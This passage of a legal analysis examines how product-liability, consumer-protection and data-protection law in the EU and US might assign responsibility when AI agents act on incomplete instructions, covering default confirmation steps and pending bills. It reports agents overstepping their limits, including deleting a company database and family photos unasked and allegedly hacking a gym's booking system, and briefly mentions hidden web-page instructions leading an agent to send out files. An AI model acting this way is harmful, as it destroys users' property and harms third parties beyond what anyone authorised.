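### Safeguards that a user has declined or switched off

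Long before AI agents existed, manufacturers that sold machines with optional safety devices were sued over accidents that the missing device might have prevented. These cases are the closest existing law on defaults, because the courts had to decide whether the device should have been standard.

In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999), the New York Court of Appeals considered a school bus that reversed into one of the bus company's own drivers. The manufacturer offered an alarm that sounded automatically in reverse gear. The company's president had declined it because "it screams" and the bus yard was in a residential neighbourhood where people already complained about noise. He told drivers to use the horn instead. The court held that the manufacturer is not liable for leaving out an optional device if three conditions are met:

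- The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and actually knows that the device is available.
- In some normal circumstances, the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the device.
- The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of going without it in the way the buyer plans to use the product.

The question in *Fasolas* was whether these conditions could protect a manufacturer that sells to a rental shop. Elias Fasolas was killed when a tree came through the open cab of a small loader he had rented for two days. The manufacturer sold a door kit for $800 to $1,000, but the shop's $22,000 loader didn't have one. The jury awarded $1 million after the trial judge told it to consider whether the loader was safe enough for the rental market.

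The Court of Appeals ordered a new trial against the manufacturer and its distributor. DiFiore wrote that renting was only how the loader reached its user, and that the court should consider whether the rental shop could judge the need for a door. The shop's staff had testified that they asked customers about their plans. But the court did not decide that the manufacturer met the three conditions. Judge Rivera dissented because she thought the renter was best placed to weigh the risk but lacked the necessary information.

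The table applies the conditions to an AI agent whose confirmation step is off.

| Situation | Would *Scarangella* protect the developer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator switches it off on test machines that hold no real data | Yes | The administrator understands the agent and knows what it can destroy |
| A home user clicks "don't ask again" during a clean-up | Probably not | The user doesn't know which files the agent will choose next |
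| A company switches it off for everyone who uses its clean-up service | Uncertain | The company knows the product but may not know what its customers keep on their laptops |
| The step is off at first, and the user never learns that it exists | No | The user made no decision |

The last row follows from the requirement of actual knowledge. In a 2021 case in the New York courts, a truck's buyer testified that he "didn't know" a reversing alarm was available, and that was enough to put the exception in dispute. Many users would likewise not know about a setting buried four menus deep. The company in the third row resembles the rental shop but has less control. The shop's staff could refuse to rent a loader for clearing tree stumps, while the company may never read its customers' requests.

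The decision in *Scarangella* also depended on buyers having a real reason to leave the alarm off, since alarms cost money and bus yards differ in how much noise their neighbours will tolerate. A confirmation step costs almost nothing to include, and users who dislike it can turn it off. A developer that ships it switched off therefore needs a reason why most users are better off without it.

Developers may reply that an agent with hundreds of tools can't have every safeguard on at once. DiFiore accepted a similar argument about the loader, which had up to 150 attachments. But the manufacturer included the door kit as standard with the brush saw and the jackhammer, which throw debris. Developers could similarly leave confirmation on for tools that delete files or spend money, and off for tools that only read.

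Switching off a safeguard resembles removing one. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), the New York Court of Appeals held that a manufacturer was not liable after its customer cut a hole in a machine's safety gate. But in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), it let a worker's claim proceed against the maker of a forklift with an easily removed overhead guard, because the maker might have designed the forklift to be used without the guard. An off switch is more like the removable guard, because the developer built it to let users turn the safeguard off.

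New York's rules don't bind other states. In *Bexiga v. Havir* (1972), New Jersey's highest court let a worker sue the maker of a press that had no guard, although the maker expected employers to install one. The court reasoned that a manufacturer can't count on the buyer to add a safety device that the manufacturer could have fitted.

### Why a warning may not be enough

A developer might prefer to warn users that the agent can delete files permanently. The K.G.M. jurors considered whether the company knew or should have known of the danger, whether users would fail to realise it, whether the company warned them adequately, whether a reasonable company would have done so, and whether the missing warning contributed to the harm. The same questions would apply to the laptop case.

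The last question is often the hardest for claimants. Under Florida law, as the court explained in *Garcia*, people who didn't read a product's warning can't win by arguing that the warning should have been better. This is a problem for anyone who clicks through every notice without reading it. The plaintiff in *Garcia* avoided it at the first stage of the case by alleging that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers.

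Even a good warning doesn't necessarily excuse a bad design. Under the 1965 Restatement's commentary, a seller may assume that people will read and follow a warning, and a product that is safe when they do is not defective. Under the 1998 commentary, by contrast, if a manufacturer can reasonably design out a risk, a warning that leaves much of it in place is not a substitute. The newer rule suits AI agents better, because the user reads the warning once, while the agent makes new choices every day. Herbosch adds that the risks of complex AI systems are hard to describe fully.

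Even a specific warning that the agent may permanently delete files without asking doesn't tell the owner which files are at risk or when. The warning also hurts the developer's defense against a design defect claim, because a company that can describe the danger so precisely could have made the agent ask before deleting.

### The economic loss rule

Most states don't allow strict liability claims for purely economic losses. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), turbines on four ships broke down and damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court held that the companies operating the ships had no product liability claim, because contract law covers products that merely fail to work. If a clean-up agent crashes and has to be replaced, its buyer is in the same position.

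The rule allows claims for damage to *other property*, meaning property other than the defective product. In *Saratoga Fishing v. J.M. Martinac* (1997), the Supreme Court applied this to a fishing boat that caught fire and sank. Its first owner had added a skiff, a net and spare parts, and the Court treated these as other property even though he later sold them with the boat. By analogy, the photographs are separate from the agent, and PocketOS's database is separate from the Railway storage that held it. Both arguments still require a court to accept that data is property, and American courts have disagreed about whether it is.

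The rental firms and Heyneman face the same obstacle as in negligence, because they lost no property of their own.

A minority of courts have been more generous to consumers. In 1965 New Jersey's highest court let the buyer of a flawed carpet recover its lost value from the manufacturer. Twenty years later, in *Spring Motors v. Ford*, the court refused to extend this right to a company that had bought a fleet of trucks, since a business can negotiate its own warranty. Heyneman would probably count as a business and so be unable to recover even under this approach.

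A court that accepts that the photographs are property must still value them. In *Brown v. Frontier Theatres* (1963), the Texas Supreme Court allowed compensation for the sentimental value of family heirlooms destroyed in a fire, because their market value was trivial. Other states are stricter, and some limit the owner to the cost of replacement, which is of little use when no copy exists.

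## What do consumer-protection rules require of default settings?

Product liability rarely helps people who have only lost money, which is the usual result when an agent shops badly. Consumer-protection law mostly covers financial harm, and regulators can enforce it over losses too small to sue over. Several of its rules also treat a default setting the customer never changed as the seller's choice, because the seller picked it knowing most people would leave it alone.

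There is good evidence that people tend to keep default settings. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that making an option the default made people more likely to end up with it, by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). If half of an airline's customers would buy insurance when they have to opt in, an effect of that size means about three quarters would buy it when they have to opt out. The results varied widely, though. Several studies found no significant effect, and in two of them people moved away from the default. Defaults had more effect on consumer choices than on environmental ones, and more when people took the default as a recommendation or as something they already had.

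Those studies measured what people do when they have a chance to refuse, which an unreported completion doesn't give them.

A legal default can also fail if firms dislike it. In *When Nudges Fail* (2013), Willis examined a 2010 American rule that requires banks to get a customer's consent before charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off card payments. Banks earned a lot from those fees, so they wrote to customers, warned them that their cards might stop working, and made signing up very easy. Many customers agreed, especially those who overdrew most often. Willis calls such defaults "slippery". Automatic enrolment in pension plans works better partly because employers have no reason to talk people out of it.

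A law that made confirmation steps the default for AI agents could be undermined in the same way. An agent that earns commission could offer to stop asking for confirmation just after its fifth request of the evening, when the user is most likely to agree.

### Boxes that the buyer has to untick

Article 22 of the EU's 2011 Consumer Rights Directive requires sellers to get a consumer's express consent before charging for extras beyond the main purchase, such as travel insurance added to a flight. If the seller inferred consent from a default option that the consumer had to reject, the consumer is entitled to a refund of the extra payment. An airline that sells €25 of insurance through a pre-ticked box therefore owes €25 to each passenger who left the box ticked, and passengers don't have to prove that they would have refused the insurance.

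The rule covers payments for extras, but not the main price. It doesn't apply if an airline's own chatbot answers a vague request by booking the most expensive seat, because the passenger has overpaid for the flight itself rather than for an extra.

In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that people entering an online lottery did not validly consent to advertising cookies by leaving a pre-ticked box on the entry form. Entrants might not have read the text beside the box, or even noticed it, and nobody could tell afterwards which of them had agreed. The judgment covers only cookies and personal data, but its reasoning applies even more strongly when software fills in a missing instruction without telling the user, because the lottery's entrants could at least have seen the box.

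The broader Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans some practices outright, including demanding payment for things the consumer never ordered. Italy's competition authority fined two phone companies for selling SIM cards with paid voicemail and internet access already switched on. In *Wind Tre* (2018), the Court of Justice held that this fell under the ban if the companies hadn't told buyers about the services and their cost beforehand.

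A practice that isn't on the banned list is still unfair if it falls short of *professional diligence* and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's decisions. Professional diligence is the skill and care that people can reasonably expect from a trader, judged by honest market practice and good faith. It resembles the standard of care in negligence, and it applies whether a programmer fixed the default or a model generated it. Suppose customers on a shop's website choose the largest pack of washing powder 20% of the time, but the shop's AI assistant picks it in 70% of orders that don't mention a size. A regulator could use those figures as evidence that the assistant distorts what people buy. The shop might answer that the large pack is better value, which would be a good reply if the assistant picked the small pack when that was cheaper per wash.

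### Privacy and security by default

Under Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must ensure that, by default, it processes only the personal data it needs for each purpose. The duty covers how much data the organisation collects, how long it keeps them and who can see them. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €345 million, partly because it had made children's accounts public by default.

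This rule suits AI agents unusually well because it requires a result. An agent that books a physiotherapist may need to send the user's name, phone number and a note about a sore knee, but not the rest of the medical file it found in the user's email. If it attaches the file anyway, the company running it can't excuse itself by showing that no programmer told the agent to.

The duty falls on the *controller*, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A deployer that runs an agent on its own servers may well be a controller, but a developer whose software runs entirely on the user's laptop may not be. The regulation only encourages developers that are not controllers to build in privacy. Users are usually exempt when they process data for personal or household activities, so the duty may apply to no one.

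The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires manufacturers to supply connected products with a secure default configuration and a way to restore it. The main duties start on 11 December 2027. A maker of custom products can agree on different terms with a business customer, but not with a consumer. The Act covers an agent installed on a laptop, along with any online processing the agent needs to work. It mostly excludes pure cloud services, so it probably wouldn't have applied to Railway's powerful tokens, even though they look like a clear example of an insecure default.

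Security is also narrower than safety. If a web page contains hidden instructions to send the user's files to a stranger, and an agent follows them, the manufacturer may have shipped an insecure configuration. If an agent deletes family photographs while doing its job, the user is harmed without any intruder being involved. A victim may still be able to use a breach of the Act to invoke the Product Liability Directive's presumption that a product was defective.

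### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. According to the Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the regulation would keep the directive's substance. It would also add rules on subjects such as manipulative interfaces and addictive design. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Parliament and the Council haven't taken positions yet, and the rules would apply twelve months after entering into force. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, quote a timetable under which the act would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

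Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, had called for rules on agents before the proposal appeared. As Tamim (2025), in *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*, summarises his argument, an act that overlooked autonomous agents might be out of date on arrival. The Commission took up the subject in Article 26, which applies to businesses that offer consumers software able to make contracts for them. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes three settings. On first use, the consumer must choose whether to

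- confirm every contract the agent proposes,
- confirm only some contracts, using criteria such as a maximum price, or
- let the agent make contracts without confirmation.

Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, the consumer could change the setting at any time, and the business would have to record the choice in a lasting form, such as an email, according to Dolejš's Czech account, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. The proposal defines the software independently of the AI Act's definition of AI, so it may also cover a simple program that reorders coffee when the tin is empty.

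Article 26 makes people choose how freely the agent may act rather than setting a default, much like Sunstein's proposal for privacy settings. The European Law Institute's model rules leave more of that choice to the supplier. A forced choice avoids the problem of silence, but the supplier still designs the screen, and the banks Willis describes showed how much a motivated company can influence choices through design. Article 10 of the same proposal as Article 26 partly addresses this by banning interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. According to Dolejš, the banned practices include presenting a refusal as the wrong choice.

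The strictest rule concerns conflicts of interest. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict involving the seller, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer chose full autonomy for the agent. Legal 500 calls this rule a duty of loyalty written as a product specification. Under it, Riedl and Desai's overcharged shopper would at least have learned why the agent chose the more expensive seller.

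Requiring agents to disclose commissions could backfire where commissions are common. If an agent earns a commission from 40 of the 50 shops it buys from, a user who wanted no interruptions will get a disclosure with four purchases out of five. The user may approve every purchase without reading the disclosures, including the one where the conflict of interest costs them €200. A provider could avoid this by charging a subscription instead of taking commissions, which may be what the Commission hopes for.

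Most of Article 26 concerns when an agent has to ask. Suppose a user sets a limit of €600 for flights and types "book me a flight to the conference". An agent that buys a €520 ticket when a €310 one would have been good enough has stayed within the limit. The user would have to argue, as under the present directive, that the provider fell short of professional diligence. The article also doesn't help the laptop's owner, because deleting a folder isn't a contract. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough where agents are involved.

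Elsewhere the Commission was reluctant to set defaults. Businesses would have to switch off paid virtual currencies for minors until a parent approves, but for features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, Article 17 mostly requires only an off switch. According to Domínguez de Olazábal's *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), the Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks this leaves too much work to users. Among people who told the Commission they wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in. These respondents were self-selected, but research on default effects supports her point, because an off switch has little effect if most people never use it.

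### The American unfairness test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair only if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes substantial injury to consumers or is likely to.
2. Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition don't outweigh it.

The FTC has used this test against several defaults. In 2014 it brought a case against Apple over purchases inside iPhone and iPad apps. The company asked for a password before the first purchase, then let anyone holding the device buy more for fifteen minutes without entering it again. Many parents typed the password once and handed the device back to a child. One girl spent $2,600 in a game called *Tap Pet Hotel*. Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million and to get customers' express, informed consent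 before charging them.

Commissioner Joshua Wright dissented. Only a tiny share of Apple's customers had been harmed, and he thought the FTC hadn't properly weighed that harm against the convenience of everyone else. His objection concerns the third condition, and whether it succeeds depends partly on how many purchases customers made within the fifteen-minute windows. Suppose they made 200 million, and retyping the password would have taken five seconds each time, worth about 2 cents. The extra prompts would have taken $4 million worth of customers' time, well below the $32.5 million in refunds. With two billion purchases, that time would be worth $40 million, and Wright's objection would succeed. But the FTC objected that Apple never told parents about the window. It hadn't demanded a password for every purchase, and a one-sentence notice on the screen would have taken customers almost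 no time to read.

Amazon lost a similar case in 2016. When it introduced in-app purchases in 2011, it required no password. The next year it began requiring one, but only for single charges above $20, so a child could still buy one $19 item after another. Amazon pointed out that it offered parental controls and refunds. The federal judge replied that parents can't avoid charges they have no reason to expect, and counted the time they spent pursuing refunds as part of the injury. Someone who saves a card with a shopping agent is in much the same position if they aren't told that the agent can place orders without asking.

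The 2022 Epic Games case concerned a default that cost players no money. Epic's game *Fortnite* had voice and text chat on by default while it matched children with strangers, some of whom bullied or harassed them. According to the FTC, employees had urged Epic to change this since 2017, and the off switch it later added was hard to find. Epic agreed to pay a $275 million penalty for breaking children's privacy law and to keep chat off for children and teenagers unless they turn it on or, for younger children, their parents do. It paid another $245 million over confusing buttons that led players to buy things by accident. Because Epic settled, no court decided whether the chat default was unfair.

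The second condition is the easiest to meet in the laptop case. The owner had no reason to expect that an agent asked to free up space would delete the family photographs, and had no chance to stop it. The third condition depends on how the developer's alternative would have worked, and a folder from which users can recover deleted files burdens them little.

The first condition, substantial injury, is harder to meet. The FTC said in its 1980 policy statement that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, and the value of family photographs is nearly all emotional. The agency would have a stronger case if it added up what many customers paid for data recovery. It would also have to identify a practice, such as shipping the agent with permanent deletion enabled and no confirmation step. One unusual deletion by an otherwise safe product probably wouldn't be enough.

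### What the FTC has said about AI

The FTC under its current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has been reluctant to write new rules. In January 2026 its consumer-protection director said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among its planned rules (National Law Review, *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation*, 2026). A month earlier the agency had set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews. Ferguson had dissented from that order because he thought the FTC had applied unfairness too broadly by punishing a developer for what other people might do with a general-purpose tool. In April he told a Senate committee that the FTC shouldn't become "the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Hughes, *US FTC shouldn’t be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*, 2026).

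In July the FTC proposed a policy statement, not yet final, on companies that make AI systems behave "contrary to reasonable consumer expectations for objectivity and accuracy". The announcement is about undisclosed ideological aims, and in it Ferguson asks the public for experiences of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". It doesn't discuss agents that buy or delete things. But its legal basis, the usual test for deception, is broader. As Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains, a business must not mislead reasonable consumers through a material statement, omission or practice. An agent that secretly favours shops that pay commission would seem to fail that test as clearly as one that secretly favours a political party.

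Ferguson addressed agents more directly at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Ferguson objected to language that treats agents like people, because companies can use it to avoid responsibility for outcomes they caused. He argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said that audit trails "tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need logs showing who authorised a task and with what limits, and reports that the FTC has opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

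The comparison to a tool fits an agent that does what somebody told it to do. In the PocketOS case, nobody had told the agent to delete anything, so although the comparison rules out blaming the software, it doesn't identify whether the user, the deployer or the developer should answer for the choice.

Deception is probably the easier claim to bring against a developer for now. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) writes that the current administration wants to limit some enforcement theories, but that the FTC still pursues cases about false claims for AI products. If the guardrails advertised in Cursor's documentation didn't work as described, the FTC could challenge the advertising without deciding what a coding agent should do about a login problem.

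### State rules on default settings

California has come close to defining a reasonable default by statute. Since 2020, it has required makers of internet-connected devices to include reasonable security features. If people can log in to the device from outside the local network, the law accepts either a safe default, in the form of a different preset password for each device, or a requirement that the user set up new login details before first use. Oregon passed a similar law.

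A legislature could treat clean-up agents the same way, by accepting either a folder that keeps deleted files recoverable for thirty days or a confirmation step before permanent deletion. Developers would then know what the law requires. But an agent faces new choices every day, unlike a password, which is a single setting with a well-known weakness.

California's 2024 law on social media addiction requires several defaults for minors, including limits on algorithmic feeds and night-time notifications. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand for now but blocked the requirement to hide like counts by default, because of the First Amendment's protection of speech. Defaults that decide what people see are therefore open to constitutional challenge in the United States, though a default that stops a software agent from emptying the recycle bin has much less to do with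 speech.

### When a model generates the default

California's password law works because anyone can unpack the device and check its default password. The law does not cover choices that a model makes afresh each time, but Article 22 of the Consumer Rights Directive covers some of them. If a customer tells a shop's software assistant to "order the blue kettle" and it adds a three-year warranty, the shop has no express consent for the warranty. The customer should get the money for it back, although "default option" is an awkward description of a choice made for one customer and one order.

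Professional diligence, the GDPR's duty and the American unfairness test adapt better because none of them depends on a box or a button, but violations are hard to prove. An FTC lawyer could reproduce Apple's fifteen-minute window on any iPhone, whereas someone investigating a shopping assistant has to sample many vague orders and decide how many bad choices make a practice. Regulators can do this more easily than individual customers because they can demand a company's own test results.

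A generated default can also differ between customers. Suppose an assistant has learned to offer the largest pack mainly to people who write in a hurry. The default's average effect across all customers may look harmless while one group overpays every week. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive partly addresses this, because a regulator can judge a practice by its effect on a particularly vulnerable group. However, the trader must reasonably be able to foresee that effect, and the directive defines such groups by age, infirmity or credulity, without listing tiredness or being busy.

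### When the agent acts for the buyer

Most of these rules assume that the seller sets the default and a person responds to it. When a buyer uses a software agent, the agent responds instead. If the airline pre-ticks the €25 insurance and the passenger's agent leaves the tick in place, the refund should still be available, because the airline has inferred consent from an option that had to be rejected. If the box starts empty and the agent ticks it by default, the airline has received what looks like express consent. The passenger's complaint is then against the agent's supplier, but Article 22 gives no claim against a supplier who never received the €25.

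American law already leans towards treating an AI agent's clicks as the user's. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted an order that Amazon had won against the AI company Perplexity over its Comet shopping agent. Legal 500 reports that the court held, on the facts before it, that the user who directs the agent is the person accessing Amazon's systems under the federal hacking statute. The ruling wasn't about consent to a purchase, but a seller would cite it.

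Colorado's privacy law, by contrast, restricts one default that would protect privacy. Residents can use a browser signal to tell every website not to sell their data, but the signal must represent their own affirmative choice and can't be a default setting. Companies might therefore be able to ignore signals from an agent that its developer has set to refuse data sales everywhere. The rule protects businesses from defaults that someone else chose for the consumer, which applies the idea in *Planet49* to software acting for the buyer.

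Sellers may also start designing pages for software to read. A line in small grey type that no shopper would notice can change what an agent buys. The European rules depend on how the average consumer would react, but a consumer can't react to a page that only an agent has read. A court could treat misleading the agent as indirectly misleading its user, as it might if a seller lied to the buyer's human assistant. The proposed Article 26 avoids the problem when the user has chosen to confirm purchases, because the agent must show the price and the seller's identity before the user commits.

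### Who can claim the money?

The FTC Act gives victims no right to sue, so they depend on the agency's priorities. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the agency's main way of getting money back for consumers through the courts. Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing* describes a Senate bill to restore it. The FTC can still obtain refunds under some other statutes. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, over how it enrolled people in Prime. The case was based partly on a law that requires informed consent before an online subscription renews by default.

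European consumers have more rights to seek redress themselves. Since 2022, victims of an unfair commercial practice have been able to claim compensation and, where appropriate, a lower price or an end to the contract. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, people can also claim compensation for distress, but they must prove they suffered some damage.

| Rule | Does it work for generated completions? | Can the victim claim money? |
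|---|---|---|
| Consumer Rights Directive, Article 22 | Only for paid extras | Yes, the extra payment |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Yes, with evidence of a pattern or a broken promise | Yes, consumers only |
| GDPR, Article 25 | Yes, if a controller runs the agent | Yes, on proof of damage |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Only for security weaknesses | No, but a breach may help a product liability claim |
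| Digital Fairness Act, Article 26 (proposed) | Yes, for contracts | Probably, through the rules on unfair practices |
| FTC Act, section 5 | Yes, with evidence of a practice | No |
| California's password law | No | No, only public lawyers can enforce it |

The laptop's owner may have a claim under the second row because they bought the agent, although the deletion itself wasn't a purchase. If the company advertised that users could give the agent a job and go to bed, and that wasn't safe, the advertisement may have misled the owner into buying it.

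The European rules on unfair practices don't protect PocketOS or Heyneman because they were acting for their businesses. American law is less strict about who counts as a consumer. In 2008, a federal court in Illinois accepted that small businesses can count as consumers under the FTC Act, but only the FTC could enforce the Act against Cursor's maker.

Every state also has its own law against unfair or deceptive practices, and most of these let victims sue. California's Unfair Competition Law lets businesses that have lost money sue, but private claimants can recover only what the defendant took from them. Heyneman paid his €4,000 to the organisers in Davos, so even if Tasklet's defaults were unfair, he could recover no more than his subscription from Shortwave. If the conduct took place mainly in Massachusetts, that state's law lets a business recover its actual losses from an unfair practice,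 and at least double those losses if the defendant acted knowingly.

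## What have American legislators enacted and proposed?

American legislators have enacted very little about who is liable when an agent fills in missing instructions badly. California and Utah have each barred one defense, and most other measures are still bills or drafts. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) sorts the options into liability for those at fault, immunity for developers that accept audits and disclosure, and compensation funds that pay victims without deciding who was to blame. Legislators have tried liability far more often than immunity.

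Two cases help to compare the measures. Suppose a landlord asks an agent to cut the heating bill, and it sets an empty flat to 12 degrees. Most plumbers would call that safe, but a pipe behind a badly insulated wall freezes, and the flood does $6,000 of damage to a neighbour's furniture. The completion was reasonable but still caused harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a man in Australia who wanted a place in a full fitness class. His agent allegedly broke into the gym's booking software and gave him another customer's place. That completion was unreasonable, although the user got what he wanted.

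### Blaming the software

California's AB 316 became law on 13 October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, adding section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0. Under the section, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would conflict with this rule in California.

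The section still allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. Senators clarified this by amendment in September 2025, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. A foreseeability defence requires evidence, which distinguishes it from the forbidden argument, though the two can sound similar. The developer in the laptop case can't win by showing that nobody told the agent to delete the photographs, but it might win by showing that neither its own tests nor earlier incidents gave any reason to expect such a deletion.

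AB 316 treats developers, modifiers and users alike and creates no new duty for any of them, so it doesn't settle who should pay. The claimant still has to prove negligence, a product defect or some other ground for liability. If the neighbour sues both the landlord and the developer over the burst pipe, neither can use the agent's autonomy as a defence. But both can show that 12 degrees was a sensible setting, so the neighbour probably recovers nothing.

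If the agent had instead turned the heating off during a frost, AB 316 would let the landlord and the developer blame each other, and a jury would divide the fault. When several defendants are liable, California generally lets the claimant collect the whole economic loss from any one of them, so the neighbour could collect the $6,000 from the landlord and leave the landlord to pursue the developer.

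The rule also has a gap, because it covers only defendants who developed, modified or used the AI. If California law governed the PocketOS dispute, Cursor's maker couldn't blame the agent's autonomy, but Railway arguably could, because it only carried out the agent's command.

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, in force since May 2024, is narrower. A business accused of breaking the state's consumer-protection laws can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or carried out the act. If a shop's AI assistant tells customers that a warranty is compulsory, the shop is as responsible as if a salesperson had said it. The state can act even if every customer ignored the assistant, whereas a claimant relying on AB 316 must show some harm.

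But removing an excuse doesn't prove the violation, because many of the deceptive practices listed in Utah's main consumer statute require the business to have acted knowingly or intentionally. If the assistant made up the compulsory warranty last night, the shop may still be able to argue that nobody there knew about it. The Act doesn't cover the burst pipe, which involves no deceptive sale, or the fitness class, where the user wasn't a business.

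### What other states have tried

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers and deployers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and housing, to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. A company that followed the Act's rules on risk management, assessments and notices was presumed to have taken that care. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act.

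Suppose a Colorado landlord asks an agent to "shortlist the most reliable applicants", and the agent fills in the missing criteria by downgrading everyone from certain neighbourhoods. If this excluded far more applicants of one race, the attorney general could have investigated. The presumption in the company's favour would have depended on whether it had followed the required procedures, not on whether ranking people by neighbourhood was reasonable.

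The duty of care never took effect. In August 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 it replaced the Act with a narrower one, due to start in January 2027. The new Act drops the duty and relies mainly on notices, the correction of wrong data and human review of adverse decisions. It would help a rejected applicant find and challenge the agent's choice, but it doesn't require the choice to be reasonable. Neither version would cover the burst pipe or the fitness class.

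Rhode Island's S 358, introduced in 2025 but not passed that year, would have made developers strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using the AI. The claimant would not have had to show that the developer was careless. Unusually for strict liability, though, the claimant would have had to show that the system's conduct would have been negligent, or an intentional tort or crime, if a person had behaved that way. The bill also excluded harm that the user had intended or could reasonably have anticipated.

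The developer would therefore not have paid for the burst pipe, because a careful caretaker might also have chosen 12 degrees. It could have been liable for the fitness class, because a person who hacked the booking system would have broken the law, unless the user should have expected the hacking when he asked for a place in a full class. Of the state measures here, this one came closest to testing what the software filled in. It would not have helped the laptop's owner or Heyneman, because both were users.

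An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have given developers a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage if a state-approved private body had certified their AI models. The Senate's appropriations committee held the bill back that May. One argument for this approach is that it addresses Ramakrishnan's worry about developers avoiding research whose results could be used against them, because a developer that opened its tests to an auditor would get protection in return.

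The drawback is that an auditor certifies a model before it acts. If an auditor had certified the model in the PocketOS case, and a court treated the deleted data as property, the certificate might protect the developer no matter how foolish the deletion was. The defence would add little in the burst pipe case, because a careful developer would probably win anyway.

Some newer bills build on product liability. Senator Rachel Ventura's bill in Illinois, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (Illinois General Assembly), covers defective designs, poor warnings and broken express warranties. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill under which victims of catastrophic harm from frontier models would not have to prove negligence or a defect. Its definition of catastrophic harm includes the deaths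 of at least 100 people, so it would not apply to most instruction gaps.

Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute would matter more for ordinary losses. It would classify frontier models as products and direct courts to consider whether the developer's control mechanisms, safety protocols and pre-release testing were adequate. Several companies in the supply chain could each be liable for the whole loss. If a court counted a confirmation step as a control mechanism, a claimant could rely on its absence without first having to argue that software is a product.

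### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. By June 2026 the Judiciary Committee had taken no action on it, according to BillTrack50. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. A developer would be liable for harm caused by a careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty, or a defective condition that made the product unreasonably dangerous. As under the 1998 Restatement, claimants alleging a defective design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

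The bill fits generated completions better than older product law does. Its definition of "design" includes unexpected skills or behaviours that appear in the product, so a developer would struggle to argue that a strange completion wasn't part of the design. A court could also infer a defect without proof of exactly what went wrong, if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes don't fully explain it. Hacking a gym's booking system to get one person into a class would probably meet that test, but a pipe freezing behind a badly insulated wall in a flat heated to 12 degrees probably wouldn't.

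The bill defines "harm" to include financial injury, so the usual bar on claims for pure economic loss would no longer block Heyneman's claim. He would still have to show that Tasklet was defectively designed, for example because it didn't stop for approval before committing him to a payment. The bill would also void terms of service that unreasonably limit liability for such harm, which could include a cap of a few hundred dollars.

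PocketOS might do worse because of how the bill is drafted. The bill defines a "person" to include companies and contains rules on harm to businesses, but it allows only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals to sue. A court reading this literally would not let PocketOS sue, or any rental firm that was a company. The sponsors probably did not intend this, and a small amendment would fix it.

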